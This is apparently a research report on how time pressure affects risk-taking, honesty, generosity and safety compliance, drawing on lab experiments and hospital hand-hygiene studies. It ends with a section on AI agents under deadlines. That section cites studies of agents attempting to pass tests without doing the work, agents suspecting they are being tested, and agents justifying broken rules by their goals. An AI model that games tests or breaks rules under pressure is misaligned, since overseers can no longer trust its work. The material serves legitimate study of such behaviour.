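In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), a report that became a journal article in 1988, Payne, Bettman and Johnson recorded in more detail what hurried people look at. Sixteen students at Duke University chose among sets of four gambles, each with four possible payouts. A computer screen hid the payouts and probabilities behind boxes, and a box opened only while the student pointed at it with a mouse. The students had unlimited time for half the choices and 15 seconds each for the rest.

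Under the time limit, students opened an average of 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely outcome (40 percent, up from 37). They also more often compared all the gambles on a single outcome instead of studying one gamble fully before moving to the next. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, also sped up, but they hardly changed what they looked at and did not change how they compared the gambles.

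Payne and colleagues suggested that people under time pressure first work faster, then ignore the less important information, and switch to a simpler rule only if that is not enough. This order is plausible but poorly supported, because it rests on a comparison between two small groups. Judging by the p values, the statistical tests also treated every choice as independent, although each student made 40. Even with that assumption, which makes significance easier to reach, the main measure of a switch to simpler rules just missed significance (p of about 0.059).

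A computer simulation in the same report shows why using a simpler rule can be sensible. Payne and colleagues represented time pressure as a limit on the number of basic steps, such as reading a number or comparing two. They scored each rule on a scale from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for weighing all the information about every option without a limit. Under the tightest limit, the thorough rule scored 0.2 in one setting because it ran out of steps before processing all the options. The score of a simpler rule, which discards every option that does badly on the most important attribute and then moves to the next attribute, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56.

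The students seem to have learned something similar. Time pressure made their choices worse in the first half of the session, but by the second half their hurried choices were about as good as their unhurried ones.

A simpler decision rule can also leave out safety even when a person cares about it as much as before. Suppose a nurse normally weighs urgency, pain and the risk of infection when she decides what to do next. In a hurry, she looks at urgency first. If that settles the decision, she stops before considering infection, which an observer could mistake for caring less about it.

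### Forty years of conflicting results

*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5 percent of the effects and reduced it in 61.5 percent. These percentages reflect only the direction of each effect, so a difference too small to distinguish from zero counts as much as a large one. Even so, they don't fit well with the idea that hurry generally makes people reckless.

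Belli and colleagues found that several features of the experiments helped to explain the disagreement.

| Feature of the experiment | Risk-taking under time pressure |
|---|---|
| Compares a time limit with no limit, rather than a tight limit with a looser one | Higher |
| Uses an ambiguous time limit rather than an objective one | Lower |
| Describes the odds, rather than letting people learn them by trial and error | Lower |
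| Presents the outcomes as losses rather than gains | Lower |
| Asks people to make a choice, rather than measuring their attitude to risk | Lower |

Ben Zur and Breznitz compared tight time limits with looser ones, told participants the odds and asked them to make choices, and each of these methods favours caution. Belli and colleagues also found that culture made no difference by itself but affected how people responded to losses when hurried. Hurried people tended to gamble to avoid a loss in places such as India, where the researchers say people put more weight on economic and physical security, but tended to refuse such gambles in places such as the United States.

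These findings do not clearly predict how someone will act at work. A mechanic learns the danger of skipping a check mostly from experience, which favours risk-taking. But being late may feel like a loss, which favours caution in some cultures and risk-taking in others.

Individual experiments have produced mixed results. In the first experiment in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description* (Wegier and Spaniol, 2015), 40 Canadian students chose between options such as $1 for certain and a 20 percent chance of $4. The time limit cut the average decision time from 4.6 seconds to 2.7. It raised the share of gambles the students took from 34 to 40 percent when they stood to gain (p = 0.09) and lowered it from 38 to 32 percent when they stood to lose (p = 0.039). In a second experiment, 49 students learned the odds by sampling the outcomes, and time pressure had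 no detectable effect. This is weak evidence of no effect, since each group had only about 25 people and the groups differed in self-control.

In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) found that hurry made people more cautious about losses but did not change their choices about gains. Saqib and Chan (2015) proposed that hurry reverses people's usual attitudes to risk, making them take more risks over gains and fewer over losses, because hurried people come to expect the best possible gain or the worst possible loss and judge other outcomes against it. Yet in a series of experiments with more than 1,700 people in three countries, hurried participants took fewer risks over gains and more over losses than participants who had to wait before answering.

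### How random choices can look like a taste for risk

Part of the confusion may come from treating mistakes as preferences. Suppose a woman with plenty of time takes the riskier of two gambles in 30 percent of her choices. In a hurry, she presses a key at random for one choice in five. She now takes the riskier gamble in 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34 percent of her choices, so she seems bolder, although her preferences haven't changed. If she had started at 70 percent, the same random presses would have brought her down to 66, and she would seem more cautious.

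Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, tried to separate mistakes from preferences. In their first experiment, 43 current and former students in Basel chose between pairs of gambles. They took the riskier gamble 36 percent of the time when they had 30 seconds per choice and 40 percent when they had 2 seconds. In a second experiment, with 60 students, the share rose from 34 percent with a 30-second limit to 38 percent with a personal limit that averaged about 4 seconds. Both increases were statistically significant, and many researchers would have reported them as a stronger preference for risk.

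Olschewski and Rieskamp instead fitted a model with one number for a person's attitude to risk and another for how random her choices are. In the model, a gamble's value to her is

value = expected payout + *β* × spread of payouts,

where *β* is negative if she dislikes risk. If the riskier gamble is worth *D* more to her than the safer one, she chooses it with probability Φ(*D*/*θ*). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and *θ* measures randomness. When *θ* is large, even a clear difference in value leaves her choice close to a coin toss.

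In the first experiment, time pressure left *β* almost unchanged but raised *θ*, the randomness of people's choices, from 0.15 to 0.32. If the riskier gamble is worth 0.1 less to someone than the safer one, this rise means she picks it 38 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. If it is worth 0.1 more to her, she picks it 62 percent of the time instead of 75 percent. The second experiment gave the same result, with a smaller rise in *θ*.

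The best evidence, which does not depend on the model, comes from pairs in the second experiment in which one gamble was better than the other whatever a person thought of risk. Hurry raised the share of mistaken choices from 3.3 to 9.7 percent when the worse gamble was the riskier one, and from 16.8 to 22.5 percent when it was the safer one. If hurry had simply given people more taste for risk, they would have made fewer mistakes of the second kind.

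Dror, Busemeyer and Basola had made a related prediction in 1999, using a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. They predicted that hurried people would gamble more when the chance of losing was high and less when it was low, which a single change in attitude to risk could not easily produce.

Hurry may do more than make choices more random. In the first Basel experiment, the estimated share of people who used a simple rule, such as comparing only the worst outcomes, rose from 4 to 23 percent under time pressure. The second experiment showed a similar rise, but with less clear evidence. Students who ran out of time could not choose, so the hurried data lack the choices they hesitated over longest. The experiments in three countries also estimated randomness separately and still found that hurry changed attitudes to risk, though less reliably for gains than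 for losses.

The same arithmetic applies to safety rules. Most people follow most safety rules most of the time, so random behaviour almost always lowers their compliance and makes them look reckless. Suppose the nurse cleans her hands on 90 percent of the occasions that require it. If hurry makes her act at random on one occasion in ten, her rate falls to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 percent. She now fails to clean her hands on 14 percent of occasions instead of 10, although she cares about infection as much as ever and did not deliberately take any shortcuts.

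### Does honesty take time?

To study lying, psychologists often ask people to roll a die under a paper cup, where nobody else can see it, and pay them more for reporting a higher number. Researchers cannot tell who lied, but honest reports should average 3.5. In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)* (2012), Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer ran two experiments with 72 people each and found that people with little time to report gave higher numbers than people with ample time. They concluded that the tendency to cheat is automatic and that people need time to overcome it.

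Die rolls vary so much that 72 people are too few for this method. If the experimenters split them evenly, the average rolls reported by two completely honest groups would differ by 0.8 or more about one time in 20, so only widespread lying would stand out clearly.

Foerster, Pfister and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)* (2013), arguing that honesty is the quicker response. Shalvi and colleagues replied in *Honesty requires time* (2013) that their critics' findings supported the original conclusion. Some later experiments found that time pressure made people more honest, and at least one found no effect.

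In 2020, another team published two preregistered attempts to repeat the second of the 2012 experiments. The first had 428 people and found almost no link between time pressure and cheating (a correlation of 0.05). It tested people in large groups, unlike the original, so the team ran a second with 297 people in small groups and found a correlation of 0.03. The results were about 16 and 10 times as probable under the hypothesis that time pressure had no effect as under the hypothesis that it increased cheating. A small effect is still possible, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the larger study runs from about −0.04 to 0.14. The team also reanalysed the 2012 data with the same Bayesian approach and found that they were only weak evidence for an effect.

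*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis and colleagues, 2019), published between the original experiments and these replications, offered a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. This meta-analysis covered experiments that used time limits or other means to push people to rely on intuition. The experiments that measured how many people lied had 12,711 participants. When a lie harmed only an abstract victim, such as a research budget, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46 percent. If 30 percent of people would lie after careful thought, about 39 percent would lie when relying on intuition. When a lie harmed a particular person, intuition had no significant effect. Köbis and colleagues suggested that intuitive concern for other people might cancel out the intuitive wish to gain by cheating.

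If that is right, hurry should make a nurse more willing to falsify a time sheet but no more willing to endanger a patient she can see. But few of the experiments involved a particular victim, so a real effect in such cases could easily have gone undetected. In *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied both time pressure and the type of victim in a preregistered experiment with 764 people, and found no significant effect of time pressure on cheating.

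There is also reason to distrust the wider literature that the meta-analysis drew on. Bartoš (2024), in *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, collected 286 test results from 99 articles and used their distribution to estimate how many would replicate. The estimate was low, and the distribution suggested that many unsuccessful studies were never published. Of the 61 articles that reported several results, 11 had results too consistent to be believable. Because a meta-analysis cannot fully correct for unpublished studies, the estimate of 46 percent may well be too high.

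Some of the field's best-known findings have been retracted or have failed to replicate. In 2021 a journal retracted a paper reporting that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the top rather than the bottom. In a famous 2008 experiment, people who had just recalled the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle task than people who had recalled books they had read at school. Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people for the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* and could not reproduce the effect. Both findings had encouraged the hope that a well-timed reminder would keep people honest, though neither concerned time pressure.

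### How leaving out slow people created an effect

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people are more generous when they have to decide quickly. They argued that most people learn from daily life that cooperation pays, so it becomes a habit, and that they notice the chance to profit by being selfish only when they stop to reflect.

In their experiment, each player in a group of four received $4 and decided how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and shared it equally, so a player got back only one cent for every two she put in. If everyone gave everything, each would end up with $8, but a player who kept her $4 while the others gave theirs would end up with $10. The experimenters told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to think for at least 10 seconds.

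Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, using a plan Rand had helped prepare. When they counted everyone, players under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 more. When they left out everyone who had disobeyed the timing instructions, as in the original analysis, players under time pressure gave 10.37 points more.

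The gap arose because one instruction was harder to follow than the other. Under time pressure, 65.9 percent of players missed the 10-second limit, while 7.5 percent of those told to wait answered too soon. Excluding players who didn't follow the instructions therefore removed most of the slow people from the time-pressure group but few people from the other group.

Suppose that, whatever they are told, a third of people decide quickly and give 72 percent of their money, while the rest decide slowly and give 57 percent. If an experimenter hurries one group and not another, both groups give an average of 62 percent. If the experimenter then drops the slow people from the hurried group, its average rises to 72 percent. The groups now differ by 10 points, about the difference that Bouwmeester and colleagues found, even though hurrying people did not change how much they gave.

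Counting everyone has a drawback too, because if most people ignore a time limit, a study may understate the limit's effect on those who obey it. But the instructions did change how fast people decided. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group took 11 to 16 seconds on average and the other group took 22 to 34. Halving decision time did not make people noticeably more generous or more selfish.

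Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2019), in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, warn that the same problem affects experiments on risk, because people who answer in time differ from those who don't. It could also bias studies of work. Mechanics who always skip checks are probably more likely to meet a deadline. A researcher who compared only the mechanics who finished on time with a group that had no deadline would find more skipped checks in the deadline group, even if the deadline had changed nobody's behaviour.

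### Seconds to answer and hours to finish

These experiments give little support to the idea that being rushed for a few seconds makes people want to take risks, cheat or be selfish. They do not rule out that deadlines on long jobs cause such behaviour, because those deadlines are a different kind of pressure.

A limit of 2 or 10 seconds shortens the decision itself. A mechanic with two hours of work and ninety minutes to do it in has plenty of time to think about whether to skip a check, but too little time to do the check. The deadline makes each minute more valuable to her without making her think faster. She may also spend those ninety minutes committed to a single goal, long enough for her commitment to build and for her to forget other goals. A student choosing between two gambles finishes too quickly for that to happen.

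The bad choice in the laboratory tasks also saves no time, which removes the main temptation, so the tasks don't measure how much risk people would accept to finish sooner.

The short experiments are a better guide to moments at work when someone has only seconds to decide. The KLM captain at Tenerife had about that long to answer his flight engineer, and a crew descending too fast towards a runway has little more. The findings suggest that people in such moments will consider less information, use cruder rules and make more mistakes, but that their goals will stay the same.

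An experimenter could test whether a longer deadline changes what people want by putting a choice that saves no time in the middle of a long job. For example, mechanics in a simulated workshop might choose between two parts that take equally long to fit, one cheaper but more likely to fail. If mechanics who were running late chose the cheaper part more often, without also making more mistakes of every kind, saving time could not explain the difference.

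Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996), in *When time is money*, came somewhat closer to the pressure of a real job by reducing what people stood to gain the longer they deliberated, rather than cutting them off after a fixed number of seconds. Most people adapted sensibly. But when delay reduced the possible gain, people told to aim for accuracy made choices with a lower expected payoff than people told to save effort.

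## Since 2013: skipped hand-washing and bypassed checks in hospitals

Hospital staff have to clean their hands many times in a shift. Observers and electronic sensors can count how often they do it on quiet and busy days. Researchers therefore have better measurements of compliance under time pressure for hand hygiene than for almost any other safety rule.

### Hand hygiene on busy wards

Chang, Schweizer and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, used observers' records from 2005 and 2006 to analyse 42,349 occasions on which intensive care staff should have cleaned their hands. Staff complied about 40 percent of the time, and this rate held steady until there were about 30 such occasions an hour. Above that, compliance fell by about 1 percent for each additional occasion.

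Chang and colleagues also compared periods with more than 20 occasions an hour to periods with 12 or fewer. The odds of compliance were 13 percent lower in the busier periods (odds ratio 0.87, 95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 0.91). But doctors accounted for a larger share of the occasions in busy periods, and they cleaned their hands less often than nurses at every workload. Adjusting for staff type, glove use and patient isolation raised the odds ratio to 0.93 (0.89 to 0.98). If compliance started at 40 percent, it would fall to about 37 percent under the first ratio and about 38 percent under the second.

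Chang and colleagues counted all the occasions for hand cleaning that arose while an observer watched one patient's care, and more types of staff took part in the busier sessions. The figure of 30 an hour is therefore not a limit on what one person can do. Thirty hand rubs could fall to one rushed nurse or be shared among five people who each had plenty of time.

Saad, Henig and colleagues (2026), in *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments*, used bed occupancy, a measure closer to time pressure. They studied nine departments of a Tel Aviv hospital where staffing did not change with the number of patients, so each extra patient left less time for the others. Across 12,736 occasions, staff complied 78 percent of the time. Compliance fell by about 2 percent for every 10-point rise in occupancy, so if a department went from 90 to 120 percent full, its compliance would drop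 from 78 percent to about 74.

The decline was significant among doctors and healthcare assistants but not among nurses. Saad and colleagues suggest that nurses have more training in hand hygiene and see it as a core part of their job. However, the differences between the three groups were not significant. The observers also worked openly, which may have encouraged everyone to comply.

### The end of a long shift

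*The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) used far more data, covering 13.7 million occasions for hand-cleaning by 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals. Badges recorded when caregivers entered or left a patient's room, and sensors on the dispensers recorded whether they cleaned their hands. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015) reports average compliance of about 43 percent in the first hour and 35 percent in the last.

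Dai and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to fatigue. Caregivers complied more after a longer break between shifts, which supports this explanation because a longer break gives them more rest but doesn't lighten the next day's schedule. The decline was also steeper when the work was more intense, but either fatigue or hurry could explain that, since intense work is more tiring and leaves less time.

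Caregivers near the end of a shift may also be rushing to finish. Ibanez and Toffel were able to partly separate the effect of rushing from the effect of hours already worked among food inspectors, whose days varied more. In hospitals, researchers could compare the eighth hour of an 8-hour shift with the eighth hour of a 12-hour shift. Both groups would have worked equally long, but only the first would be about to go home.

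The researchers' estimate of the harm is much less convincing than their measurements. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death* reports their calculation that raising compliance by 8.7 points could prevent up to 70,000 American deaths a year. They relied on a Swiss finding that each extra point of compliance prevented 3.9 infections per 1,000 patients. At that rate, 8.7 points would prevent 34 infections per 1,000. About 50 in every 1,000 American patients get an infection in hospital, so this modest improvement would have to prevent two-thirds of those infections.

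### Rules that nobody has time to follow

Lien, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *A Potential Way to Decrease the Know-Do Gap in Hospital Infection Control*, interviewed 50 staff at two hospitals in Hanoi. One doctor said that he and his colleagues might examine 100 patients in a morning. At 30 seconds per patient, cleaning their hands would take 50 minutes, which he called "impossible to follow".

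If the morning lasts four hours, the doctor has 2.4 minutes for each patient. If he needs all of that time for the examination, following the rule would take 290 minutes instead of the 240 he has, a time ratio of about 1.2. This assumes one cleaning per patient. Cleaning his hands separately before and after each examination would raise the ratio to 1.4.

Following the hand-cleaning rule takes up much less of the day elsewhere. Chang and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate by Voss and Widmer that 12 intensive care workers would together need four hours per eight-hour shift to clean their hands with alcohol rub every time the rule requires it. That is 20 minutes each, or about 4 percent of their working time. Besides lacking time, staff in the Hanoi hospitals had too few sinks and too little soap, and one doctor said staff sometimes didn't use the cleaning liquid when they had it.

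Following every rule can be impossible even when each one seems reasonable. A *BMJ* article quoted by HIFA, a health information forum, describes a simulation in which an American family doctor with 2,500 patients would need up to 27 hours per working day to follow and document every applicable guideline.

It is hard to say what counts as a violation when the schedule leaves too little time to follow the rule. Suppose the Hanoi doctor can spare 20 minutes in the morning, enough to clean his hands for 40 of his 100 patients. He has to break the rule for the other 60, but he can choose which patients those are. If he cleans his hands before touching open wounds and skips it for patients who look healthy, he is doing about as well as the schedule allows. If he never cleans his hands, the schedule accounts for 60 of the omissions and he is responsible for the other 40. An observer who only counted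 omissions could not tell which 40 those were, and blaming the doctor for all 100 would excuse whoever set the schedule.

Doctors seem to decide whether to follow a recommendation partly by how long it takes. Van den Berg, de Bakker and colleagues (2009), in *Labour intensity of guidelines may have a greater effect on adherence*, found that Dutch general practitioners (GPs) were less likely to follow recommendations that took extra time and more likely to follow those that saved it. The number of patients a GP saw did not significantly predict adherence. This fits the idea that doctors accept some risk to save time, even when their workload is ordinary.

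According to *GPs balance between professional guidelines and time pressure*, NIVEL's summary of its own study, GPs who followed the guidelines less were more satisfied with the time they had. Perhaps skipping parts of the guidelines gave them more time. If so, surveys that compare how rushed people feel with how often they break rules could miss a real effect of time pressure, because breaking the rules makes people feel less rushed.

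### Crowded emergency departments

*Hand hygiene practices for prevention of health care-associated infections* (Issa, Dunne and Dunne, 2022) reviews 20 studies of emergency departments. It reports that overcrowding raised poor compliance by 63 percent in an American study by Carter and colleagues (2016). This misreads an odds ratio of 0.63, which means that the odds of staff cleaning their hands were 37 percent lower during overcrowding. Carter and colleagues observed 1,673 occasions for hand-cleaning and found that staff complied 67 percent of the time when the department was not crowded. The last column below applies their odds ratios to that 67 percent.

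| Level of crowding | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Approximate compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Not crowded | 1 | 67% |
| Overcrowded | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.75) | 53% |
| Severely overcrowded | 0.63 (0.46 to 0.86) | 56% |
| Dangerously overcrowded | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.55) | 44% |

Severe overcrowding therefore raised the share of missed occasions from 33 percent to about 44, an increase of a third. The effect is still much larger than in Tel Aviv, but crowding involves more than a lack of time. Staff complied less when they treated patients in hallways, where there may be no dispenser within reach, whereas every bed in Tel Aviv had its own hand rub.

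Some emergency work may leave no time for hand hygiene. In another of the reviewed studies, Haac and colleagues used video to observe the treatment of 30 seriously injured patients. Staff should have cleaned their hands about 34 times per patient, which at 20 seconds each would take more than 11 minutes of staff time. They did so 7 percent of the time, and on none of the 178 occasions before a procedure that had to be clean, such as inserting a device. But they put on new gloves before 75 percent of surgical procedures, so they often replaced the prescribed step with a quicker one.

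For more routine emergency care, Reardon and colleagues estimated that using hand rub before and after wearing gloves would take a typical doctor 39 to 108 seconds an hour, which they considered manageable. But only 3 percent of the rubs they observed lasted the recommended 20 seconds, so doing it properly would take longer.

### What hurried doctors leave out

In *The influence of time pressure on adherence to guidelines in primary care* (2013), Tsiga, Panagopoulou and colleagues gave 34 Greek GPs four written cases of viral respiratory infection, two with a time limit and two without. The GPs answered questions about what they would ask, examine, diagnose and recommend. Tsiga and colleagues set the limit for each question by timing 12 other GPs and subtracting one standard deviation from their average time. When an on-screen countdown ended, the next part of the case appeared whether or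 not the GP had finished.

| What the GPs did | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examined the nervous system | 82% | 41% |
| Asked about disturbed consciousness | 13% | 1% |
| Advised against smoking | 13% | 0% |
| Listened to the lungs | 94% | 99% |
| Looked at the throat | 90% | 85% |
| Told the patient to return if symptoms persisted or got worse | 53% | 53% |
| Diagnosed a viral infection | 99% | 99% |
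| Average confidence in the diagnosis | 86% | 63% |

The first three differences and the drop in confidence were statistically significant, and the others were not. Overall, hurried GPs asked fewer of the recommended questions about symptoms and carried out fewer of the recommended examinations. The published averages for examinations, 5.69 and 4.48 out of six, cannot be right, because the percentages for the six examinations add up to only about 3.6 and 3.0. Hurried GPs have the lower average in both sets of figures.

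The GPs kept the steps most relevant to an ordinary chest infection and dropped those that could reveal meningitis, which is rare but can kill. This resembles attention narrowing, with meningitis as the peripheral concern. It could also be sensible prioritising, or the GPs may have typed the usual examinations first and run out of time for the rest. They had to stop at the time limit, so the experiment does not show what they would have chosen to skip if they could have run late.

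The unchanged accuracy is not very reassuring, because every patient in the experiment had a viral infection. A GP who always diagnosed a viral infection would have got every case right. Including one patient with meningitis would have shown whether the skipped examinations mattered.

Prescription records suggest that pressure also affects treatment. *Physicians under Pressure* reports that English GPs prescribed 6.4 percent more broad-spectrum antibiotics, which guidelines tell them to limit, as the pressure on them increased. It also cites Neprash and Barnett, who found that doctors became 33 percent more likely to prescribe opioids as the working day went on, and 17 percent more likely when their appointments were running late. The 17 percent figure is better evidence of the effect of hurry, because tiredness could also explain the rise over the day, though late-running clinics may have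 had more difficult patients.

### Full hospitals and deaths

In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015) examined whether overcrowding increased deaths among 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions, such as heart attacks, in 83 German hospitals. Deaths in the first week after admission rose sharply once occupancy passed 92.5 percent. About 17 percent of the patients experienced occupancy above this level, and Kuntz and colleagues estimate that it accounted for one in seven of the deaths among them.

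Kuntz and colleagues argue that a hospital can absorb extra patients for a while, for example by having managers step in. Once it has used up these reserves, staff have to ration care, and stress hormones make them more prone to error. Rationing is a deliberate trade-off, unlike stress-induced error, but death records cannot show how much each contributed to deaths. Patients may also be sicker when hospitals are full, and comparisons of busy and quiet periods can only partly correct for that.

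### Skipping with and without noticing

Interviews can help show whether staff know they are skipping a step. *Infection prevention behaviour among hospital nursing staff* (Arvidsson, Lindberg and Skytt, 2025) reports group discussions with 27 nurses and assistant nurses in Sweden, who described skipping steps both knowingly and unknowingly. One nurse said that when short of time she worked quickly, "maybe at the expense of hygiene routines", because she would feel bad about leaving work for the next colleague. Like some of the seminarians, she was torn between two obligations.

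Other omissions were unintended. Staff said that interruptions made them lose focus, and that under stress they skipped planning and then forgot to bring what they needed. One shortcut could therefore lead to another. For example, some toilets had no gloves or aprons, so a nurse who arrived with an unsteady patient and had forgotten to bring them had to choose between leaving the patient and knowingly breaking the hygiene rules.

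Like surveys, these discussions rely on memory and honesty, so they probably understate both kinds of omission. Two of the eight units that Arvidsson and colleagues invited declined because they were too busy, so the study may have missed the most hurried staff.

Time pressure is also only one of many reasons for skipping a step. *Factors contributing to healthcare professionals' adaptive capacity with hospital standardization* (Tsandila-Kalakou, Wiig and Aase, 2023) reviewed 57 studies of why hospital staff follow or adapt rules. Besides time and workload, the reasons included staff's confidence in their own judgement, doubts about the rule and concern for patients' feelings. For instance, some staff avoided face masks so that patients would not feel stigmatised.

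### Pressure that a surgical team creates for itself

In *Time pressure and teamwork*, a thesis that includes the Dutch surgical case study, Van Harten (2026) argues that the surgical team created much of its own time pressure, whereas most of the other studies treat such pressure as imposed on staff. She spent 103 hours with the team of about 45 people, whose operations were nearly all planned in advance. The team admired speed, and some surgeons became restless while waiting for the anaesthetist even when there was little to do. The department's manager said she would have preferred fewer operations, because the hospital was not paid for the extra ones.

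The team also avoided conflicts about time. The nurses' day ended at four o'clock and the surgeons' at six, so they disagreed about what counted as running late, but they rarely discussed it. Once, a senior nurse realised by eleven that the day's operations would not fit. She waited for a suitable moment, then asked the surgeon to decide what could be done, and he rearranged the work with the other operating rooms. She did not expect younger nurses to dare to do the same.

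Van Harten studied how rushed people felt and did not measure their workload or time, so her conclusion that the pressure did not come from workload is too strong. The manager also described a large supply of patients. The case does show that a team can sometimes remove the pressure by changing its plan.

Surgeons often skipped a new morning briefing when the team was pressed for time, but everyone always carried out the established "time-out", a check just before the first incision. Even a surgeon who privately doubted that the time-out made patients safer did it. Van Harten suggests that habits withstand time pressure because they need little conscious attention. The process that makes shortcuts routine could therefore also protect safety checks.

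### What hospitals have tried

In *Improving hand hygiene compliance in the emergency department*, Scheithauer, Kamerseder and colleagues (2013) tried to raise compliance in a German hospital without adding to the workload. They reorganised invasive procedures, such as inserting a drip, so that hand hygiene fitted better into the order of the work, and they taught staff and gave them feedback. The table compares their results with those of three other programmes that Issa and colleagues reviewed.

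| Programme in emergency departments | Compliance before | Compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganised procedures, teaching and feedback (Germany) | 21% | 45% |
| Teaching, reminders and feedback (Netherlands) | 18% | 46% |
| Training and role models (Italy) | 14% | 45%, and still 45% a year later |
| Training and a $5,000 prize for the best hospital (Japan) | 16% | 7% |

None of these programmes depended on giving staff more time. If compliance can more than double with much the same staff and patients, many of the skipped hand rubs must have been possible. But the studies compared the same departments before and after the programmes, so other changes could have contributed, and staff may have tried harder because observers were watching. In the Italian study, compliance among doctors fell from 51 percent just after the programme to 37 percent a year later, a decline not visible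 in the overall average.

Making hand hygiene more convenient does not always increase compliance. Lankford, Zembower and colleagues observed staff before and after a move to a new hospital designed for easier access to sinks (*Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on Hand Hygiene*). Compliance fell from 53 to 23 percent. One possible reason is that the move broke habits tied to the old building.

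Electronic monitoring had a longer effect, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Caregivers who wore tracking badges cleaned their hands more often for 20 months, but after three years they were back to the level of the first month, which was still better than before the monitoring began. The programme also seemed to weaken caregivers' own motivation.

The evidence on surgical checks is thinner. Nurses in the Dutch team said the morning briefing saved time because it revealed missing equipment early. A surgeon reported that operations started later when the team introduced the briefing, but that start times gradually returned to normal. Van Harten did not measure whether the briefing made patients safer.

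Adding staff would be the most direct remedy for time pressure. Chang and colleagues and Saad and colleagues both recommend it, but neither study tested it. *Production Pressures* (Carayon, 2007) also recommends planning for absences and supporting anyone who stops work that seems unsafe. Carayon warns that this support has to be real. At an American car factory, workers were officially allowed to stop the assembly line when they had a problem, but those who did were singled out as the weak link.

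## Since 2023: what AI agents do when given deadlines

A nurse who falls behind has less time for each patient whether or not anyone mentions it, but an AI agent's deadline may be only a sentence in its instructions, such as "finish by 09:00", that the software running the agent doesn't enforce. A deadline can also be an enforced limit, where the software stops the agent after a certain number of steps, amount of text or running time. Or it can be a penalty, so that a late answer earns less credit or none. Only the enforced limit restricts what the agent can do. The instruction and the penalty matter only if the agent takes them into account, or if its training has already made it quick.

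*Late but Valuable* (2026) shows how severe a real time limit can be. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and many write "thinking" tokens before they answer. Under a limit of 2.1 seconds, 97 percent of answers without thinking tokens arrived on time, as did 10 percent of those with 1 to 150. None of the 454 answers with more than 150 arrived on time, although these brought the largest gains.

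Agents are also poor at keeping track of time. *AgentTime* (2026), a paper on whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, describes an earlier test of whether they notice that their information is out of date. Agents kept failing this test even when they could see timestamps. An agent that knows only that it has 30 minutes may therefore have little idea when 25 have passed.

The wording of a deadline can matter more than the information in it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated under several time limits. Some were told the limit once at the start, some saw the seconds left at every turn, and some were reminded at every turn that the deadline was approaching and they should act with urgency. The agents with the vague reminder closed more deals than those with the exact countdown. Agents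 also did well when the limit was set in turns instead of seconds. The experiment varied almost nothing except the deadline, but it measured how many deals closed rather than whether agents broke rules.

### Tight deadlines and impossible ones

The time ratio from the start of this report works for agents too, with steps in place of minutes. Suppose a task takes 40 steps when an agent does every required check. With a limit of 44 steps the ratio is 0.91, which is tight, but a careful agent can finish by the rules. With a limit of 36 the ratio is 1.11, and no agent can finish by the rules. It can only stop and say so, ask for more steps, or break a rule, much like the Hanoi doctor with 100 patients. A skipped check is more worrying at 44 steps than at 36, because with 44 the agent had enough steps to do every check.

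Agents may also behave differently when a deadline is obviously impossible. *SCARCE* (2026) studied groups of coding agents that bid for working time, and some agents had 0 seconds left. Several of these reasoned that the honest course was to request no time, but some of them also suspected that the situation was a test of their honesty. Their honesty is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave under deadlines that look like ordinary work.

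*SWE-Marathon* (2026), which set agents very long software tasks, reported that attempts to pass the tests without doing the work used 5 to 45 percent as many tokens as honest attempts. At those rates, an agent whose honest plan would exceed its token budget by 20 percent could attempt a shortcut with at most 54 percent of the budget. None of the shortcut attempts in the study earned a reward, and the comparison does not show that agents with smaller budgets make more of them.

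### Pressure from several sources at once

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes three sources of pressure on agents. The first is a shortage of resources, such as too few steps or too little time to finish the required checks. The second is friction, such as tools that keep failing or rules too rigid for the situation. The third is social pressure, as when a user pleads, stresses the urgency or offers a forbidden option that would work.

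Jiang and Tang built 1,000 test cases from three existing sets of agent tasks (planning trips, using websites and calling online tools) and from medical scenarios of their own. In each case the agent had a goal and some strict rules, and the pressure was either low or high. They measured the average share of the applicable rules that an agent satisfied at each step. They also had GPT-4o read the agents' written reasoning and score it from 0 to 5. An agent that refused to break the rule scored 0, one that broke it through confusion or forgetfulness scored 2, and one that argued that the goal justified breaking it scored 5.

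| Model | Rules satisfied, low pressure | Rules satisfied, high pressure | High pressure, with the remedy | Average reasoning score |
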